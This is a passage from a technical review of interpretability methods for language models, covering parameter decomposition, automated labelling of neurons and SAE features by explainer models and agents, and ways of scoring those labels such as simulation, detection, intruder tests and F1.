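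But the six are only part of the computation. They can produce "her", but they don't suppress the other pathways that would predict something else. One sign of this is that they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. The team suspects that much of the earlier research on small "circuits" inside models has the same problem, because those circuits were rarely tested against an adversary. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since the adversary can still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

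The team repeated the search with "prince" in place of "princess" and found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the original 150 at the same positions. The small set for "prince" seemed less specific to gender. When the team ran the "princess" prompt with only the "prince" set, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns unless something in the text overrides that default.

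The connections in these graphs are also approximate. The team uses gradients to estimate how much one subcomponent influences another. Gradients measure the effect of a very small change on one particular prompt. The resulting graph shows roughly where information flows, but it isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

### Rewriting the emoticons

If a subcomponent is a real part of the model's mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. The team found six subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP that are important on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and mostly inactive on the same character elsewhere. They changed the write direction of one subcomponent to point toward the token "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The main text describes this change as replacing the write direction, while a figure caption describes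 it as adding to the existing direction.

The edit needed no training and worked as intended. The team compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed text in general more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures, as Goodfire acknowledges.

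The team also says it picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be harder. On the other hand, this was the first editing technique it tried. The decomposition also gave LoRA some help, because the team found the training examples by looking for tokens on which the chosen subcomponent was important. The experiment is good evidence that the label correctly describes what this subcomponent does, but not that VPD is a better way to edit a model.

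### Where VPD breaks down

The decomposition withstands only a short adversarial search. After 20 steps of optimisation, the adversary's masks produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, rising to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore severely damages the output, which the third requirement was meant to rule out.

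But perfect robustness may not be the right goal. Suppose a model has 100 circuits that it isn't using on some input, and because of superposition, half of them each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel. An adversary could remove the 50 that subtract and leave an error of 5, even though the model isn't using any of the circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues require the adversary to use the same masks for a whole batch of texts during evaluation, so that it looks for systematic faults instead of this kind of noise. The divergence of 40.2 occurred despite this restriction. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think a better decomposition could be much more robust.

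The machine-written labels have errors too. Two query subcomponents are mainly active just after the first token of a text, but their labels omit this. Another label omits that its subcomponent is important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun. The team noticed these errors while studying particular subcomponents by hand, so the examples don't show the error rate across all 10,000 or so.

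Different training runs also give different subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in a second run and report an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the write directions and 0.51 for the read directions. Two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity near zero, so the runs share some structure, but a label written for a subcomponent in one run often won't fit its closest counterpart in another.

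It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models. On an intruder test where guessing would score 20%, its components scored 37% in GPT-2 small but only 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B. When the team removed the VPD components that seemed to affect a chosen SAE feature most, the effect was no more specific to that feature than when they removed components at random.

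These tests are reason for caution about VPD, but they aren't conclusive. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and they decomposed single matrices, not whole models. They also trained on 2 billion tokens, while the original VPD run used about 13 billion. VPD's inventors say that several settings usually need retuning for each new model.

The rival method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs each rank-one piece with a feature of the activations and uses the piece only when that feature is active. It also learns to match the matrix's own output, a more direct training signal in a deep model than the final prediction. ASPD scored between 57% and 68% on the same intruder tests. Removing its components was 2.7 to 6.7 times as specific to a single chosen feature as removing random ones.

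But ASPD doesn't require that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's ablation losses and left them out because the results were mixed or worse. The method therefore doesn't directly prevent pieces from cancelling each other, as P and N do.

They also mention sparse weight decomposition, a related circuit-tracing method that splits each weight matrix into two factors, both mostly zeros. They consider its parts only somewhat interpretable.

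### Decomposing only what one task uses

A researcher who doesn't need a complete decomposition can use targeted parameter decomposition, introduced by Vigouroux and Sharkey, which looks only for the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs. It trains on these inputs together with ordinary text. The subcomponents have to account for the chosen inputs, while the remainder, Δ, can handle everything else. The ordinary text is necessary because the chosen inputs cover only part of the activation space, so training on them alone could leave the subcomponents with arbitrary effects on other inputs.

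For the same four-layer model, the method found 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On English and on other programming languages, the divergence was 2 or more.

The most convincing test used a 12-layer model that completes the common Python lines "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents for these prompts. They chose two pairs, each with one subcomponent specific to "np" and one specific to "pd", and swapped the write directions within each pair, with some rescaling. The model then predicted "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had never rewarded the subcomponents for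 supporting such a swap, so the swap's success is better evidence than reconstruction alone that they are parts of the mechanism.

However, these associations are easy to edit because they are short and memorised, and general knowledge about the world will probably be harder to edit. The method may also miss mechanisms that duplicate each other, because a few of them can be enough to reproduce the output. Its subcomponents are not identical to those from a full decomposition, because they describe only what the model does with the chosen inputs.

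### Labelling single weights

All these methods have to learn pieces before they can label them. But in a weight-sparse model, which is trained with nearly all of its weights forced to zero, the remaining weights may be simple enough to label individually. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) built an automated pipeline to test this.

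The pipeline sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads short passages around those places and writes candidate labels. Each label includes a small Python function that predicts whether the weight should matter at a given token. In one successful case, the function checked whether the token was "import" or "from".

To score a candidate, the pipeline removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only where the function predicts that it matters. The recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns. The inverse is the same share when the pipeline instead restores the weight only where the function predicts that it doesn't matter. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

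Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it at the predicted tokens lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it at all the other tokens lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best candidate scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all tokens, a limit that rules out a function that selects every token.

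Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two weight-sparse models, one trained on Python code and one on simple stories. For comparison, they also tested two ordinary, dense models: a counterpart of the story model, and Pythia-70m, trained on general text. They sampled only nonzero weights from the MLP layers.

| Interpretable weights | Text used to write the label | One new sample of text | Reliable over ten new samples |
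|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which match the results for one new sample of text. The last column is a better guide, because a weight can pass a single test by luck. By that standard, about 10 to 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models are interpretable, and at most 1.5% in the dense ones. The abstract of the full paper gives a different range for sparse models, 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any column of the paper's results table.

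The percentages also depend on which language model writes the labels. Rates from four labelling models differed by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher rates. What a label may refer to matters as well. For one weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best function that could use only the current token scored −0.98. When the function could also use the eight tokens before it, the score rose to 0.83. Some weights that fail the test may therefore have a clear role that these short functions can't express.

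Labels for single weights can give more detail than a label for the whole neuron. One neuron in the sparse code model seems to detect numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights have separate labels, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that is active on verbs such as "said" and "whispered" also has input weights that lower its activation on "thought" and "believed". A label based only on the neuron's activations would miss this. However, the weight labels predict only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

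## Having a language model write the labels

Even the small four-layer model in the last section had nearly 10,000 subcomponents to describe, so researchers give most of the work to a second language model, called the explainer. It reads text on which a part was active and writes a short description of that part. *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model internals, announced in November 2026 that the site had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

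### OpenAI's first version

The method goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. The team ran GPT-2 on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations, wrote them out with one token and its activation on each line, and asked GPT-4 what the neuron responds to.

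GPT-4 then tested each label by using it to predict the neuron's activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the label using the neuron's responses to them. OpenAI also noted that the labels describe only a neuron's inputs. A neuron that is active on full stops would get the same label whether it helped the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

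The list format is awkward to read and takes four times as many tokens as the text itself. Lee and colleagues instead gave the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average rating of the labels rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 it barely changed, from 4.37 to 4.40. The raters were five of the paper's authors, who did not know which prompt had produced which label. With a strong explainer, the main benefit of the simpler format is apparently the shorter prompt.

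### EleutherAI's open pipeline

The most common form today comes from the research group EleutherAI, which adapted the method to SAE features and released its code. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, sets out the steps:

1. Run the subject model on 10 million tokens of general text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active.
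2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens that contain at least one active token.
3. Put markers around the active tokens and list their activations after the passage.
4. Ask the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of what the passages have in common.

The prompt also contains worked examples. In one, the marked words include "over the moon" and "than meets the eye", and the description is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

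Writing labels this way costs about $200 per million features. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and testing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Much of the saving comes from cheaper tests.

The pipeline can't label a feature that is never active in the chosen text. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. A feature that looks "dead" may therefore be active in other text.

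### Top examples or a spread of strengths

OpenAI's five excerpts were the ones with the very highest activations. These give the clearest signal, but they can make a label too broad or too narrow. Take an invented feature with the following activations:

| Passage | Activation |
|---|---|
| I sobbed all through Dad's funeral | 9.1 |
| I have cried every night since she died | 8.7 |
| My heart broke when we buried him | 8.4 |
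| I still keep his coat by the door, a year after he died | 3.2 |
| We scattered Mum's ashes in June | 2.6 |
| I never deleted my late brother's number | 1.9 |
| The widow wept at the graveside | 0 |
| I was sad to miss the party | 0 |

An explainer that receives only the top three passages will probably write "sadness". All three are plainly sad, and it could be a coincidence that they are also about a death and in the first person. The next three passages contain no words for sadness but, like the first three, have a speaker who has lost someone, so the label becomes "first-person grief". The last two passages support the new label, because "sadness" would wrongly predict activity on both.

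The same thing happens with real features. EleutherAI's explainer used one feature's top passages to label it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Passages from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the new label covered them. A language model then used each label to tell active text from inactive text, a task on which guessing is right half the time. It was 74 to 80% accurate with the first label and 93 to 95% accurate with the second.

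A wider sample can also hide the pattern. Another feature's top passages were about food and eating, and a label based on them was 89% accurate. When the explainer was given passages from the whole range of activations, it wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and quantities, and accuracy fell to between 54 and 57%. Weak activations often have less to do with a feature's main subject, and here they seem to have obscured it.

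On average, the choice matters less than these cases suggest. The median accuracy at judging marked tokens was 77% for labels based on an even spread of strengths and 73% for labels based on top passages. The medians for judging whole passages were 74% and 72%. Since the better choice varies so much between features, it makes sense to write a label each way and keep the one that tests better.

### Passages where the feature is inactive

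EleutherAI's explainer receives only passages where the feature is active, so it has no evidence of when the feature is inactive. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" fits every active passage, and only an inactive passage containing "stop", such as "the bus stop", would show that the label is too broad.

Adding random inactive passages to the prompt would rarely help. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of text, and a random passage is unlikely to contain "stop". The useful contrasts are near misses, like the weeping widow in the invented example. These have to be searched for or written, which the agents described at the end of this section do automatically.

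### Prompt length and explainer size

EleutherAI also varied the other settings on a test set of more than 500 features. The table gives the median accuracy of the resulting labels on the same two tests. The explainer was Llama 70B with 40 passages, except where the first column gives another value.

| Setting | Judging marked tokens | Judging whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passages | 73% | 71% |
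| 40 passages | 76% | 74% |
| 60 passages | 75% | 73% |
| Explainer told to reason step by step | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 8B as explainer | 70% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 75% | 75% |
| A person as explainer (100 features) | 75% | 74% |
| Random label | 51% | 51% |

Giving the explainer more passages helped, up to about 40, but step-by-step reasoning used more compute without improving the labels. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was a clearly worse explainer than the 70-billion one, but Claude was no better than the larger Llama, possibly because the prompts had been tuned for Llama. A person did no better on these two tests, though the person's labels scored higher on a third test, which required predicting the strength of each activation. The remaining errors may therefore come as much from the passages, or from features with no simple description, as from the explainer.

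Changing the length of the passages made little difference. But 32-token passages will produce poor labels for a feature that depends on text a page earlier, because the explainer doesn't receive that text. The team left such features for later work.

### Labels based on the output

Some features can't be understood from their inputs alone. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found no pattern in them. When it was also given the tokens that the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself", it corrected its label to mention female pronouns.

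At the 2025 ACL conference, Gur-Arieh and colleagues presented two ways to write such labels. The first, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives the explainer the 50 tokens it promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random prompts with and without the feature held at a high value, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Neither requires a search through millions of tokens, because VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and TokenChange only a few short runs of the model.

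Labels from top examples are better at describing what activates a part of the model, while VocabProj labels are better at describing its effect on the output. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels from top examples passed a test about inputs 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj labels. To test labels on outputs, a language model was shown three sets of text and had to pick the one written while the labelled feature was amplified. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, it chose correctly 49% of the time with labels from top examples and 57% with VocabProj labels, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

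The output methods can also describe features that look dead because no known text activates them. The team took 1,850 such features and built prompts from the tokens that each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. A single token after the start-of-text marker was usually enough to activate a feature.

Both methods describe a feature with words from the model's vocabulary, so they will work poorly on a feature that tracks, say, a token's position in the text.

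### How often the two kinds of label disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features from Gemma 2 2B. For 41% of the features, the two labels were similar. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on political events and milestones and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

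The two labels therefore differed for 59% of the features. The first section reported 70.7% from another study of the same model. The figures probably differ because the two teams used different standards for calling labels "similar". Both teams kept only features whose two labels had passed their tests. In both studies, a label based on inputs alone would misdescribe what most features do to the output.

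Even output labels can look alike when the features do different things. In May 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported groups of features with similar descriptions, where only one feature in each group affected the answer when researchers suppressed it. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to be about blue, judging by the tokens they promoted. The top examples for one of them, and its effects on later features, showed that it was not specific to blue.

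### The J-lens

The logit lens that VocabProj uses leaves out what later layers do to a direction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for their average effect. Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The team computes one for every pair of positions t and t′, where t′ is the same as t or later, and averages over the positions and 1,000 prompts:

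J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The vector h is the activation at the chosen layer, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later in the text. To label a single part, a researcher can replace h with that part's output direction.

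Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding uses the first number as the score for "king" and the second as the score for "queen". For the direction (3, 0) in a middle layer, the logit lens returns "king". Now suppose that raising the first number by 1 in that layer doesn't change the first number in the final layer, but raises the second by 1 on half the prompts and by 2 on the other half. The average increase is 1.5, so the average Jacobian turns (3, 0) into (0, 4.5), and the J-lens returns "queen".

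The lens can return words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the top words at middle layers included "halfway" and "done". But the lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. Its results for roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it returns little more than the model's next output in the last layers.

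Averaging also makes the lens better at finding some directions than others. A direction that raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half has an average effect of zero, so the lens will miss it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens more readily finds directions along which a small change grows strongly and consistently as it passes through the model.

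It is not clear how well the lens works on small models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is a reason for caution with models of this size, but it is weaker evidence about large models such as Claude, whose later layers have more opportunity to transform a direction. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, accepts the paper's main claims and expects the lens to be useful but limited, for example for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour. The lens's word lists are likewise best treated as first drafts of labels.

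### Reading both sides from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) label features without the text or the explainer. The dot product of an SAE feature's encoder weights with each token's embedding shows which input tokens should switch the feature on. Applying the unembedding to the feature's decoder direction, as VocabProj does, shows which output tokens it promotes. The top tokens serve as the label. For example, one feature's list included "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

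Many lists are jumbled, so Liu and Deng keep a feature only if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. They set each threshold at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so this figure depends partly on their choice. The spelling rule is also strict. The invented grief feature might promote "funeral", "mourning" and "tears", which a reader would see are related, but it could still fail because the spellings differ.

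In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed in the first layers when judged by output tokens, but more than half did in the last. The pass rate when judged by input tokens was high at first but negligible after the first third of the model. A researcher who used only output tokens would therefore find almost nothing to label in the early layers.

To check the output labels, Liu and Deng removed features while the model was running and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. They compared each feature that had passed the criteria with one of the same strength that had failed. Removing the passing feature caused the larger change in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Typical changes were 0.8 to 7.1 logits for passing features and 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones. The labels that pass are therefore reliable about direct effects on the output. Most features still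 need another method, and some may mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes, which no list of tokens would describe.

### Agents that test and revise their labels

Unlike a one-shot explainer, an agent can check its guess by writing new text that should separate two possible labels, running the subject model on it and revising. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents one such system, InterpAgent. It starts with one or more candidate labels and, for each, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then records the results. It scores the candidates on seven measures, looks at where the best ones fail and proposes new versions.

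For one feature in Gemma 2, the one-shot label was about expressing knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the text also had to be in informal French. When two unrelated labels perform about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic. It did this for a feature that seemed to fit both computer code and medical research terms.

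In the main result, a revised label ranked above the one-shot label for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, although the Claude figure comes from only 60 features. The agent could make up to four revisions, and the comparison counted a win if any of them came first. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revised one would come first 80% of the time, so the win rates are less impressive than they look. The French example shows that revision can fix a bad label, but the win rates don't show how much it usually helps.

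The agent DAFI, which Liu and colleagues built for the study behind the 70.7% figure, gives better evidence because it measures how far each score moves. DAFI writes one label for the input, one for the output and one for the connection between them. It tests each separately, so if the input label fails, it can rewrite that label and keep the rest. It can also search for activating tokens by putting each word in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the word, instead of searching a large corpus.

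On 100 Gemma 2 features, revision raised DAFI's input score from 82.1% to 91.4% when it started from existing examples, and from 72.7% to 88.5% when it started from the short templates. SAGE, an earlier agent that describes only inputs, scored 78.3%. The gain was larger for output scores, where DAFI scored 66.7% and one-shot labels from TokenChange scored 27.8%.

The output labels show effects that a conventional label leaves out. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "Isolation and individualism". DAFI found that it is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Someone who amplified this feature to make a model write about independence would also make those three words more likely.

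DAFI has an advantage in these comparisons because it revises its labels against the same scores that the study reports. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also both wrote the labels and did most of the judging. When GPT-5.6 Sol rejudged the output labels, it agreed on 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions, so the output results don't depend much on the choice of judge.

DAFI also saves successful revisions as notes to help with later features. After it had worked through 120 features, the share of new features for which all three labels passed had risen from 58% to 92%, with most of the gain in the first 20.

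With all this testing, DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, while a one-shot label takes about 1,000. Labelling a dictionary of 16,000 features with DAFI would take about 12 billion tokens, so agents make most sense for features that a researcher already has a reason to care about. InterpAgent can help find them. Given groups of prompts, such as Spanish text and text in other languages, it looks for features that are more active on one group, and a language model then screens the candidates. In the language tests, between 0.2% and 4% of the candidates passed.

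## Scoring the labels

A language model asked for a label will write one even when the passages it is shown have nothing in common. Researchers therefore test a label by giving it to a language model called the scorer, which has to predict something about the feature without seeing its activations. The methods differ in what the scorer predicts and how much compute they use.

### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer reads the label and predicts an activation for every token in a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones p:

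r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The sums run over all the tokens, and ā and p̄ are the average activation and the average prediction. Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the scorer missed the weak activation on the last token. Doubling all the predictions would leave r unchanged, so the predictions don't need to match the feature's scale.

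OpenAI introduced simulation in its 2023 project, with GPT-4 as the scorer. Most neurons are rarely active, so the team tested each label on a mixture of random passages and those that activated the neuron most. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. The OpenAI team also searched for directions that were easier to describe, by labelling a direction, adjusting it to raise its score, and repeating. These directions had an average score of 0.718. Because the search selected for high scores, that figure doesn't show how well labels fit the directions the model uses.

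Newer scorers have not changed the scores much. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) compared three scorers on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, all using GPT-4's original labels. The average score was 0.160 with GPT-4's published predictions, 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Chen did not test a current frontier model, which might do better.

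Chen also tested 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small on ordinary web text. Jev scored 0.331 and Llama 0.194. When Chen shuffled the labels between features, both scores fell below 0.02, so the labels contain information. But a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the activations.

### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced tests that need less compute and check whether a feature is active, not how strongly. In detection, the scorer reads several passages and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has markers around some of its tokens, and the scorer decides whether the markers are in the right places. Ignoring strength loses little information, because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly every token.

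The two tests catch different mistakes. The last section described a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't". The label "the word stop" identifies the right token in every active passage, so it would do well at fuzzing, but in detection it would also match "the bus stop". The label "prohibitions" has the opposite problem, because it fits the passages but doesn't indicate which word activates the feature.

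The table gives EleutherAI's estimates for testing each feature on 100 passages, at the prices of the time.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | Same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

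The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, and providers of leading closed models did not offer these. A fifth option uses a small embedding model to measure how similar the label is to each passage. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores agree poorly with human judgement.

### Intruder detection

All these tests score the feature and the label together, so a low score could mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving out the label. A judge reads five passages and has to find the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature at similar strengths, while the intruder activates only other features. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

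Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% when the other four passages were among the feature's strongest. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

If people can find the intruder but the label scores poorly at detection, the problem is probably the label. Rewriting the label is unlikely to help if people can't find the intruder.

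In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge would pick out that passage only about 20% of the time, by chance. When one passage came from the weakest tenth of activations and four came from the strongest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. Weak activations can therefore differ in kind from strong ones.

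### Intervention scoring

Intervention scoring tests a label for what the feature does to the output. The model writes one text normally and another with the feature amplified. The scorer reads each text, and the score is how much more probable it finds the label after the amplified one:

S = average of [log P(label | amplified text) − log P(label | normal text)]

Suppose the label is "reputation", and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.08 after the amplified text. The difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39, and the final score is the average of this difference over many prompts. Very strong amplification can make the test too easy, because anyone could guess the label if the model wrote "reputation" over and over. EleutherAI therefore compares scores only between interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

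In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. This fits the earlier examples of features that can be explained only by their effect on the model's output.

OpenAI's 2023 project proposed another causal test, ablation scoring. It replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and compares the resulting change in the model's output probabilities with the change from replacing them with the neuron's average. A score of 1 means the simulated activations caused no change, and 0 means the label was no more useful than the average. The team mostly used correlation instead because ablation scoring took a lot of compute.

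Causal tests matter because a feature can match its label closely and still have little influence on the model's output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the other name. Fifteen SAE features each responded strongly to a particular name as the answer. Ablation reduced the right name's lead by 0.7 logits, compared with an average lead of 3.73, and the model was still right on 98% of prompts with all fifteen features removed. The more selective features tended to have less causal effect (r = −0.56). This is a small sample from one task in an old model, but a test based only on activations could not have shown how little these features affected the answer.

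### Near misses

Detection scores depend heavily on which inactive passages the test includes. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects.

Suppose a feature is active on passages about grief, but its label is "negative emotion". The table shows this label with two sets of inactive passages.

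| Inactive passages | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | (1.0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 |
| Angry and fearful text | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | (1.0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65 |

Random text is mostly unemotional, so it can show only that the label is about the right general subject. The angry and fearful passages, often called hard negatives, test whether the label is specific enough.

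EleutherAI's researchers tried something similar in 2024, taking the inactive passages from each feature's ten closest neighbours in the dictionary. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. Some of this drop may not be due to poor labels, because similar features are often active on the same passages and the researchers had not removed those passages from the test.

### Rare features

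Even a label that does well on random text can be wrong most of the time in practice. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of passages, and its label leads the scorer to accept every active passage and just 1% of the inactive ones. In 100,000 passages:

- 100 are active, and the scorer accepts all of them.
- 99,900 are inactive, and the scorer accepts 999 of them.
- Precision, the share of accepted passages that are really active, is 100 / 1,099, or about 9%.

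The balanced accuracy is 0.995, but someone who used this label to find the feature in ordinary text would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

A small test can't rule out low precision. EleutherAI scored each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. If the true error rate on inactive passages were 3%, a test with 100 of them would show no errors about 5% of the time, even though the label's precision would be about 3%.

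Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested which scores fall when a label gets worse. In one test, they randomly removed half of the inputs that correctly match a neuron's concept, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they added wrong inputs at random until the original set had doubled, to imitate a label that is too broad. They ran both tests on vision and language models, and a score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons each time. They also required it to pass on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly.

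| Score | Share of neurons where it fell: label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random passages | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the share of active inputs that the label accepts. Recall alone can't detect a label that is too broad, because accepting more inputs never lowers it. F1 passed, as did correlation on a random sample and three other scores.

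The rare feature above shows why balanced accuracy failed. A perfect label selects only the 100 active passages. If a label also selected 100 inactive ones, F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy would fall only to 0.9995, because the scorer would still correctly reject the other 99,800 inactive passages. Balanced accuracy did pass the test for neurons active on more than a tenth of inputs.

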